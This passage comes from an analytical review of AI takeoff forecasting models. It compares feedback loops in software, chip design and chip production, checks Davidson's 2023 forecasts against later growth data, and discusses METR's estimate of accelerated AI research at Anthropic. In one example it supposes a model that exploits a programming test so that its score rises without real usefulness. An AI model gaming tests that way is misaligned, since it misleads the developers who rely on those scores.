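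In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier and may now be overreacting. He notes that small changes in an accelerating trend can move its endpoint a long way.

### If part of taste improves slowly

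The model gives AI a single level of taste, as if every part of choosing and interpreting experiments improved at the same rate. Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) builds a variant that splits taste into "transfer" and "validity". In this variant, researchers test ideas in small experiments and then try the best one at full scale. Transfer is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and validity is how well the measured gain reflects real value.

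Suppose a new training method raises a small model's score on a programming test. A company can find out whether the gain transfers to a large model by training one and running the same test, and AI can learn from many such results. It takes longer to find out whether the higher score means the model is more useful to programmers. The model may have learned to exploit the test, and its users may need months to notice. Bodkin therefore expects AI to improve much more slowly at judging validity than at judging transfer.

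With the project's rate of three standard deviations a year for both transfer and validity, his model puts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the July 2027 that he reports as the project's median. Lowering only the validity rate, to 0.5, delays TED-AI by 20 months, to February 2029.

Bodkin's variant makes the wait for TED-AI nearly four times as long, counting from November 2026, when he published it. Validity improves at a sixth of the rate, but the wait grows less than sixfold because computing and the other part of taste keep improving and speed up research as a whole.

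Sherburn's results can't establish which rate is right, because they show how efficiently AI raises a score but not whether the score is worth raising (its validity). A small change is enough to move TED-AI from 2027 to 2029, which is a good reason to doubt any forecast precise to within a few months. But Bodkin's slower case still takes less than two and a half years, so it gives little support to the view that the process will take decades.

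### What the model gains and loses by leaving out the economy

The AI Futures Project models one company rather than the world, so it needs far fewer guesses. It doesn't have to estimate how much of the economy AI could automate, how soon investors will notice, or how much the remaining human tasks limit output. The model's central quantities are also easier to observe than Davidson's task shares, since a company can estimate how much AI speeds up its research. New evidence could therefore contradict the model within a year of its release.

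The drawback is that computing power follows the same path however capable AI becomes. If AI earned enormous sums, companies would buy more chips, and AI might also help to design and produce them. Lifland thinks this could matter even within a year. It was one of his main reasons for putting the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 percent, compared with the model's 43 percent. A fixed path could also be too optimistic, since investors might lose confidence and cut spending. Bodkin considers a fixed path reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash.

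Leaving out the economy also makes the later milestones less reliable. The model simulates AI's ability at AI research and then converts it into ability at other work, a step the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. AI might need years of experience in hospitals or law firms before it could match the experts there, and the simulation doesn't represent how it would get that experience.

The model also can't show how quickly very capable AI would change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics once AI can do all the intellectual work in them. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think the physical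 world will change slowly. The arrival of TED-AI in 2027 wouldn't by itself prove them wrong.

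## Which feedback loops each model includes

AI can speed up its own development by writing better algorithms, designing better chips, helping factories make more chips, or earning money that pays for all three. The table shows which of these four feedback loops each model computes, which it replaces with an assumed trend, and which it leaves out.

| Model | Software | Chip design | Chip production | Revenue reinvested in AI |
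|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | Computed: AI does research | Computed: AI does research | Mostly assumed, but faster if the economy grows faster | Mostly assumed, but rises with world output |
| GATE | Computed: money only | Computed: money only | Computed: money only | Computed |
| Korinek and Suh, main scenarios | Assumed, in one trend | Assumed, in one trend | Assumed, in one trend | Computed for capital in general |
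| Jones and Tonetti | Computed, in one loop for all research | Computed, in one loop for all research | Absent | Computed, in the same loop |
| Forethought's software models | Computed: AI does research | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model | Computed: AI does research | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

### AI as a researcher and AI as a source of money

The FTM and GATE both include a software loop, but AI contributes to it differently in each. In the FTM, AI takes over whatever research tasks it can do. After the wake-up, Davidson lets the share of the world's compute used to run AI software researchers rise to about 20 percent. GATE has no human or AI researchers. Its planner pays for progress in chips and algorithms, and AI contributes to that progress only by making the world richer.

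A dollar therefore buys the same amount of research in GATE no matter how cheap AI labour becomes. If better algorithms let the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers, research immediately gets ten times as much AI labour in the FTM, but in GATE it gets nothing extra until output has grown and the planner has spent some of the gain on research.

The difference is large even for a modest amount of automation. If AI goes from doing 10 percent of tasks to doing 30 percent, research input in the FTM grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on how many AI copies developers run. In GATE, the same step raises world output by about half, which speeds up software progress by only 6 percent if research keeps its share of output.

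The FTM models the investment feedback loop less fully. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a loop in which better AI has economic impact, which leads to more investment and then still better AI, but the simulation computes only the part in which spending rises with world output. Davidson set the rest by hand, and Greenblatt preferred GATE on this point.

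### From a better chip design to more computing

The chip-design loop requires AI to first increase the amount of chip research. Davidson estimates that cumulative chip research has been growing by about 5 percent a year. If AI suddenly doubled the yearly research effort, the cumulative total would grow by 10 percent a year, and computing per dollar would immediately improve twice as fast. Hiring has a slower effect, because a research budget growing by 17 percent a year takes about four years to double.

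An existing production line can often make a chip with a new layout, but smaller transistors usually require new equipment or a new building. Engineers also have to manufacture test chips before they can measure how well an idea works. The FTM includes a delay between chip research and the production of the best chips. GATE has no such delay, so an improvement applies to the next chips the planner buys.

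Even then, a better design improves only new chips. Suppose chips wear out at 30 percent a year, as in GATE, and the industry makes just enough to replace them. A design that doubles computing per dollar raises the world's computing power by 26 percent after one year and 78 percent after five. A software improvement of the same size doubles effective compute on the first day.

The gap is smaller when the industry is growing fast, because more of the chips in use are new. If the world's computing were already doubling every year, the better design would add 63 percent within a year. Software would still have an advantage in any takeoff that lasts only a year or two.

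### From money to more factories

Making more chips of the same design takes even longer. The *GATE* paper cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a factory's construction to production, near the low end of the two to five years that Davidson found. To estimate growth, the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that the experts at each factory can help build one more while training its staff. The number of factories then doubles every two to five years, growing 14 to 35 percent a year.

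Davidson considers even that assumption aggressive. He would be surprised by growth above 40 percent, which would double chip production in less than 21 months. Skilled staff are one constraint. TSMC's revenue grew by about 14 percent a year in the decade to 2021 while its workforce grew by about 8 percent, and he doubts the company could sustain 30 percent growth without hiring faster. AI might relieve a shortage of engineers fairly quickly, but a new factory also needs specialised machines, whose makers would have to expand too.

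The FTM limits how fast the chip industry can expand but leaves out the higher prices that a shortage would cause. GATE includes steeply rising prices but doesn't limit the speed of expansion, so a rich enough planner can get more chips within the same year without waiting for construction. Real buyers can't do this, so chip production is probably too responsive in GATE's early years, when the planner spends most heavily relative to what exists.

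Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the production loop no longer has to wait for people. A technical note from Coefficient Giving describes the feedback with the ratio of yearly output to machine capital. If $2 of machines produce $1 of output a year, the ratio is 0.5, and

growth rate of machines = share of output reinvested × 0.5 − depreciation

With depreciation of 5 percent, reinvesting a quarter of output grows the stock of machines by 7.5 percent a year, and reinvesting half grows it by 20 percent. The note adds that land, energy or materials could run short. Even without shortages, this loop is slow unless the machines also get more productive or people reinvest far more than they do now.

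GATE caps usable computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year because of heat. The cap is based on the theoretical efficiency of standard transistor technology and on 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth. It is about ten orders of magnitude above the computing available for running AI at the start of 2025. A year-long training run of 10^30 physical FLOP, which could be enough for full automation in GATE, would use less than a hundred-millionth of the cap. Electricity could run short much earlier, but neither model represents power stations or grid connections separately.

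### What happens when the loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the loops through a network of research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

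A simplified case with two sectors, software and chip design, makes the condition easier to see. Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to effective compute, and AI supplies a share f of the research labour in each sector. The condition for a single loop, f × r > 1, then becomes

(f × r for software) + (f × r for chips) > 1

Suppose AI does all software research and r for software is 0.8, about what Lifland's inputs to the AI Futures Model implied. The software loop alone then slows down. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research, and r for chips is 5.2 as in the FTM, the sum of the two r values, each weighted by the share of research AI does, is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5.2 = 1.06, and progress accelerates. If r for chips is instead 1.8, as the exponents in the GATE paper imply, the sum is 0.89 and progress slows down.

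The economic loop could make up the difference. If each doubling of effective compute raises output by 10 percent, and spending on chips rises with it, the loop adds about 0.14 and brings the sum to 1.03. Three loops that would each die out alone can therefore sustain one another. If AI did all the research in both sectors, the two research terms would add up to 6.0 with the FTM's figure for chips and 2.6 with GATE's. But chip research also needs laboratories and equipment, so AI's share of it may stay well below 100 percent.

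In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Here, a singularity means that the equations reach infinity by a fixed date, so Ord's objection applies again. The more useful finding is that an explosion could still happen with software returns below 1, a much-disputed possibility, if AI also contributed a little to other research.

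Bottlenecks could weaken this conclusion because, if tasks are complementary, f falls as AI labour becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes "quickly enough" more precise. It separates efficiency, which lets the same chips supply more AI labour, from capability, which lets AI do more of the tasks in research. For each, the test is whether doubling cumulative research effort produces more than one doubling. Efficiency is easy to measure in doublings because it is an amount of effective compute. For capability, the quantity that has to double is the most research anyone could do with unlimited AI labour:

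ceiling on research = human labour × (share of tasks left for people)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The exponent sets the ceiling on the gain from automation in the FTM. With Davidson's σ of 0.67, this ceiling doubles when the share of tasks left for people falls by 21 percent. The share has to fall by 29 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 38 percent if σ is 0.3. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because people become the limiting factor, and gains in capability alone stall because there is too little AI labour to use them.

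In the FTM, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks and also supplies more copies of it. Forethought's software models start after AI research is fully automated, so they need to include only efficiency gains. They are therefore a poor guide to whether the feedback loop would accelerate while people still do some of the research.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another assumption of standard growth models, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The article argues that this is implausible because only so many useful research tasks can be done in parallel, whether by people or machines. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual empirical case for one is weaker as a result.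 The objection applies much more to software and chip design than to chip production, where two factories can make about twice as many chips as one.

### The order in which the loops would start

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. Software research needs only computers, and developers can use the results on chips they already own. Chip research is also mostly cognitive work, but it depends on physical experiments and factories. Automating chip production means automating construction, equipment manufacturing and the rest of the supply chain, so it also requires robots or many human workers.

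An "AI-technology explosion" adds chip technology to the feedback loop of a software intelligence explosion, and a "full-stack explosion" also adds chip production. These broader explosions would start more gradually but could still become very fast, even if software progress levelled off early. A software explosion would tend to concentrate power in one company or country, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve many industries and countries.

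Events so far fit the first part of this order. According to Chan and colleagues, AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and is on track to do most of their research and development within a few years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the three loops together could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Combining other estimates gives a somewhat lower total of 16 to 26, with 6 to 16 from software (Davidson and Houlden) and about ten from physical computing (GATE's heat limit). With GATE's own software limit of four, the total is about 14. Most of the disagreement is therefore about software, which has no physical limit as easy to calculate as the heat limit on hardware.

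### Which loop matters when

Because the loops start at different times, one might expect investment and chip growth to matter most before full automation, software soon after, and chip production in the longer run. The FTM's results support the first part of this sequence. Just after the wake-up, before AI contributes much to research, nearly two thirds of the growth in the largest training run's effective compute comes from growth in the number of chips and in the share of them used for that run.

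Closer to full automation, the research loops become more important. Converting Davidson's median doubling times into orders of magnitude a year makes the comparison easier:

| Time before full automation | Computing per dollar | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 2 years | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

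The medians can come from different simulation runs, so adding them would be misleading. Still, chip technology and software improve at nearly the same pace until the final year, when software improves faster. AI's contribution cuts the FTM's best-guess takeoff from 12 years to five, so the feedback loops matter well before full automation.

Software may have become the main source of progress earlier than the FTM suggests. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of the one order of magnitude gained each year to software. If software also supplied all the extra progress in Lifland and colleagues' 1.7-fold speed-up, its share had risen to 1.2 of every 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 70 percent, while people still did part of the research.

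The case for software is stronger just after AI takes over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that software progress would initially speed up eightfold, which would add four orders of magnitude in a year if the pace held. More and better chips would add half an order of magnitude in that year at the recent rate. Software would still add more than chips if its progress only doubled in speed. A factory begun after full automation would take at least a year and a half to contribute anything.

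Chips play a larger role in GATE because software progress in the model has a low limit and responds weakly to spending. This is weak evidence against a period led by software progress, since the limit is speculative and the model leaves out AI researchers.

How much chip production matters in the long run depends on the limits of the other loops. GATE allows computing per dollar to improve by about five orders of magnitude. If better chips supply five of the ten orders of magnitude of growth possible before the heat limit, the other five have to come from making more chips. That would take about 52 years at Davidson's growth rate of 22 percent a year, or 12 years at 100 percent. None of these models simulates that period reliably.

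## How the 2023 model has fared since publication

Davidson published his report in June 2023, so we have three and a half years of events to compare it with. Nobody can observe his milestones directly, but he based the forecast on growth rates that people do measure, and his rate for algorithms has turned out to be several times too low.

### Growth rates since 2023

| Quantity | Davidson's assumption | Record to 2026 |
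|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubles about every 5 months |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 to 3 years | Hard to separate from spending |
| Spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | Doubles in about a year |
| Computing power of new AI chips | Grows 1.6 times a year | Grows 2.5 times a year |
| FLOP in the largest training run | Grows 3.4 times a year | Grows 2.4 to 3.2 times a year at Anthropic |

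The assumptions about spending and the largest run describe the period after the wake-up. Davidson expected slower growth before then.

Davidson's largest error concerns algorithms. Following Cotra, he assumed slower progress than most measurements showed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, more than six times the rate Davidson assumed. He wrote that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years, which would move his median date from 2043 to between 2038 and 2041. But he was probably thinking of efficiency doubling about once a year, and the new estimate implies a doubling about every five months.

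The supply of chips has also grown faster than he expected. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after an even faster surge in 2023. This figure combines spending with computing per dollar. If computing per dollar improved at Davidson's rate of about 26 percent a year, spending on AI chips grew by

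2.5 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 2 times a year

Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion, up from tens of billions when Davidson wrote.

That growth doesn't show that Davidson was wrong about how fast factories can expand. He based his estimate of 22 percent a year partly on the revenue of TSMC, which makes chips of every kind. AI chips were a small part of the industry in 2023, so their production could grow quickly by taking over lines that would otherwise have made chips for phones and laptops. Once AI chips use most of the advanced lines, their growth will depend on new factories, and his estimate may prove more accurate.

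The largest training run is the only quantity in the table that may have grown more slowly than Davidson assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure covers all stages of training and that many of the models used considerably less. Davidson put the largest run at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when he wrote. Growth from there to 10^26 over four years is 2.4 times a year. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest model, Fable, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make the growth 3.2 times a year.

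Other developers may have done larger training runs, which would bring growth closer to Davidson's rate. Most keep their figures secret, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

In orders of magnitude a year, his forecast for the period after the wake-up compares with the record like this:

| Source of growth in effective compute | Davidson, after the wake-up | Record |
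|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Physical computing in the largest run | 0.53 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Total | 0.66 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Effective compute has therefore grown about twice as fast as he expected it to grow after the wake-up. He expected algorithms to supply a fifth of the growth, but they have supplied more than 60 percent. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent gains to algorithms.

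Slow growth in training runs also leaves more room for a sudden jump. In GATE, Epoch AI assumed that about 10^28 FLOP a year was available for running AI at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's AI computing grew 2.6 times in the past year, and at that rate the supply is now around 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year. A training run of 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 0.17% to 0.5% of a year's supply. Davidson let the largest run grow to about 10% of the supply, which leaves room for one 20 to 60 times larger.

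In his simulations, many of the takeoffs lasting less than a year begin with a jump like that. Such a jump would be hard to arrange today. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so a run using a tenth of the total would take at least a fifth of their combined computing, though their share is growing.

### Where today's models fall on the scale

On Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 1 percent of cognitive tasks at 10^30 effective FLOP, 20 percent at 10^32 and all of them at 10^36. These figures assume 2020 algorithms, so a modern training run has to be converted before anyone can place it on the scale:

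effective compute = 10^26 FLOP × improvement in algorithms since 2020

The next table does this for six years of improvement at three rates. The middle rate is Epoch AI's estimate for language models. The last two columns show when the largest training run would reach each milestone if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, physical computing grew 2.5-fold each year, and AI did not speed up research any further.

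| Progress in algorithms | Improvement since 2020 | Effective compute | 20%-AI | 100%-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Davidson) | 5 times | 10^26.7 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 500 times | 10^28.7 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 47,000 times | 10^30.7 | 2027 | 2031 |

At Davidson's rate, today's models are more than three orders of magnitude below the point where AI could do 1 percent of cognitive work. That is hard to believe, because these models write most of the code at AI companies. At the sixfold rate, they fall between the 1 percent and 20 percent points, which implies that AI can do roughly 3 to 7 percent of tasks, depending on how one draws the curve between those points.

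The bottom row also gives a takeoff of a little over three years, close to Davidson's median, although it leaves out the feedback from AI to research that produced his result. The same calculation with his rate of algorithmic progress gives almost eight years. A three-year takeoff would not, by itself, show that he was right about the reasons.

The slow and fast conversions differ by about four OOMs, as much as the whole gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, which makes the central part of the model very hard to test. Suppose a careful survey found that AI could readily automate 5 percent of cognitive tasks. Davidson's scale would be almost exactly right under the fast conversion, but under the slow one, AI would have reached 5 percent with about four OOMs less effective compute than he thought necessary.

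His estimate of the training requirement is uncertain by several more orders of magnitude, so an error in one number can hide an error in the other. If AI turned out to be further along than the scale predicts, a defender could lower the requirement, raise the estimate of past algorithmic progress, or do both. A fair test would have to fix the measure of efficiency in advance, then track how many more tasks AI could do with each further order of magnitude, since that determines the size of the gap. Even so, a single efficiency number may not be suitable, because a new method can help much more with some tasks than with others.

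At the sixfold rate, effective compute in the largest training runs has grown by about 4.6 OOMs since 2022. Davidson estimates that AI could do less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks at that time. If it still can't do 20 percent, this suggests that reaching 20 percent takes more than the two OOMs in his simulation, which fits Davidson's own belief that this early stretch is long.

### Whether the wake-up has happened

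The FTM's wake-up has two parts, a capability level (6 percent of cognitive tasks) and a change in how people invest. The evidence for the change in investment is much better.

Investors have been behaving as if the wake-up had come. Spending on AI chips has doubled roughly every year since 2024, three times as fast as Davidson assumed for the period after the wake-up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the total accelerated mostly because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

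The investment seems to have come well before AI reached 6 percent. Even at the sixfold rate, the largest training run of 2024 was equivalent to only about 10^28 FLOP, two orders of magnitude short of the 1 percent mark. Either AI was already much more useful than Davidson's scale implies, or investors responded to what they expected AI to do later. GATE's planner also invests based on what AI will do later, but with perfect foresight and a far larger budget. Real investors lie between the two models, and a single trigger at 6 percent describes them poorly.

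We can't tell from revenue how much work AI can do. Todd notes that competition from open-source models pushes prices below the value customers get. A law firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month for an assistant may save thousands or hardly use it. Revenue also excludes tasks that firms could readily automate but haven't.

### Whether AI has passed 20 percent

For the economy as a whole, 20 percent would mean AI that could take over about $10 trillion of work a year. No one has measured this capability directly. The fast conversion puts today's models below that level. World output and revenue show no sign of anything so large, but they would not reflect a capability that firms had yet to use.

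Davidson's milestone also requires enough computing to run all the AI workers, though this was rarely a constraint in his simulations. At his figure of 10^16 FLOP per second for one human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, today's world supply of 6 × 10^28 FLOP a year could run about 200,000 copies. If the computing needed to run AI has fallen as fast as the computing needed to train it, the same supply could run a million copies at Davidson's rate of algorithmic improvement, or nine billion at the sixfold rate. A fifth of the world's cognitive work would take the equivalent of hundreds of millions of people, which falls between these two estimates, so a shortage of chips may or may not be holding back automation. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than the supply of computing, which suggests that any shortage is easing.

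Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 AI did 26 percent of the company's AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Davidson also tracked AI's share of research tasks, and on a simple reading that share passed 20 percent at Anthropic that summer.

However, his milestone differs slightly from Anthropic's figure. He weighted tasks by what people earned for them in 2020, and he included research on chips. Anthropic's figure covers the work its staff do now, some of which may exist only because AI made it cheap. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and AI then adds 35 hours of extra checks and small experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run. AI now does 26 percent of the work (35 of 135 hours) without taking over any of the original tasks.

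AI working under high-level supervision has also automated most of a task, but not all of it, if a researcher still has to set the goal and judge the result. However, the figure covers only the work Anthropic delegates, and AI may be capable of more. A sudden rise in trust could explain part of the jump from 1 to 26 percent, since staff might start handing over a whole class of work as soon as a model is reliable enough at it. In the FTM, going from 1 to 20 percent takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is about 20 months of growth at recent rates, or ten months if progress has doubled in speed.

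### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The FTM's central claim is that AI starts to speed up its own development well before it can do everything. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

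Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures behind this conclusion. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
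| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other developers' models. The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times rose to 1.9 with the newest internal models. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

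METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) agrees with this. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and linked it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without much help from AI.

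Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence relies on benchmarks where Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum, and METR is unsure how well those benchmarks reflect wider ability. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change.

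Still, the result surprised people who had studied the question. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues found that METR's figures were far outside what their model had predicted. Even if METR's estimate is very inaccurate, the acceleration could still be greater than most outside forecasters expected.

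### What a doubling implies about research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. AI speeds up algorithmic progress but doesn't add to the growth of training compute, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. If experiments matter as much as labour and don't speed up, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

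Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase rises further, to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Cotra describes a tenfold increase as every researcher getting ten days of work done each day, which a company couldn't achieve by hiring ten times as many people.

Davidson's equations offer a way to check this against Anthropic's automation figure. In the FTM, even unlimited AI that does 26 percent of research tasks can raise research input by at most

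[1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)]^3 ≈ 2.5 times

A fourfold increase would require AI to do at least 37 percent of the tasks, and a tenfold increase at least 54 percent. Some of the difference from 26 percent may arise because AI probably took on more work between August and October, and because the 26 percent leaves out the speedup on tasks that people still supervise closely. If these don't explain the whole difference, either the tenfold figure is too high or the tasks in AI research depend on one another less than Davidson assumed. The latter is plausible because he chose his value for that dependence on weak evidence.

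Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress runs at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by mid-July.

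In Davidson's median results from the FTM, software improves 2.5 times as fast two years before full automation of cognitive tasks as it does ten years before. Cotra's range for the acceleration in algorithms, 2 to 3 times, includes that figure. Taken literally, this match would put full automation near the end of 2028, and automation would already have passed 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy.

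But in the same simulations, world output is growing by about 35 percent a year at that point, far faster than it is growing today. Some mismatch is expected because the model leaves out deployment lags. The simulated acceleration also includes a large increase in human research effort, so a similar pace today could have different causes. Davidson allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, but the evidence from Anthropic suggests the difference is larger than his central estimate.

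### What can be judged so far

If AI passed 20 percent of research tasks in August 2026, Davidson's forecast for reaching 100 percent can now be converted into calendar dates. Strictly, the forecast covers research on chips as well as algorithms, across the whole industry, so Anthropic's figure may put the starting date too early.

| Percentile | Simulation, years | Date | Davidson's own view, years | Date |
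|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.6 | Early 2028 | 1 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2.2 | Late 2028 | 2 | 2028 |
| 50th | 4.3 | Late 2030 | 5 | 2031 |
| 80th | 9.6 | Early 2036 | 12 | 2038 |
| 90th | 14.6 | Early 2041 | 25 | 2051 |

Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures and finds that AI could plausibly be close to doing all of the company's research by the end of 2027. That would be a faster takeoff than in 90 percent of the model's simulations, but within the range Davidson considered possible. If people were still doing a large part of the research in 2036, takeoff would be slower than in 80 percent of the simulations.

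The model's general direction has been right so far. AI is speeding up its own development while people still do much of the work, research is ahead of the rest of the economy, and investment has grown enormously. These were not obvious predictions in 2023. The model's estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress was clearly wrong, and so was its expectation that most gains would come from larger training runs. The wake-up came earlier than the model's rule implies, and spending grew faster. Correcting these inputs makes 2043 look too late as a median date for full automation, probably by about a decade.

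The three-year takeoff remains untested. There is no good evidence that AI has passed 20 percent automation of cognitive tasks across the economy, so the takeoff may not have begun. Researchers also can't judge the gap of four orders of magnitude until they agree on how much algorithms have improved since 2020.

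## Objections to effective compute as the driver of automation

Today's models may have no single level of effective compute, so better measurement may not settle the four-order-of-magnitude disagreement about where they fall on Davidson's scale. Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency, which makes sense only if a better algorithm improves efficiency by the same factor in every training run and on every task. The FTM, GATE and the AI Futures Model all assume that it does.

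Trent Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, quotes the premise behind Davidson's model: "2020-era algorithms are powerful enough to reach AGI, if only provided enough compute." As a formula, it is

share of tasks AI can do = f(software efficiency × training FLOP)

where f rises with its input and reaches 100 percent at a finite value. Later ideas only lower the amount of computing needed, and none of them is indispensable.

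The premise is easy to defend if "enough" compute can mean an enormous amount. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so a large enough simulated search could presumably do it again, which is the reasoning behind Cotra's evolution anchor. But this is no reason to expect the amount to be near 10^36 FLOP, and nobody will ever run the experiment with 2020 algorithms. A more useful question is whether effective compute predicts automation with the methods people actually use.

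### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, which implies that they became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They swapped the components of a small modern transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (the leading design before transformers), improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would have given.

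They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching to the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, which also matters more at scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,400 times, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

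The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. If the difference in how the designs scale is 25 percent larger or smaller than estimated, the two changes still account for most of the gain, but its total size could change a lot.

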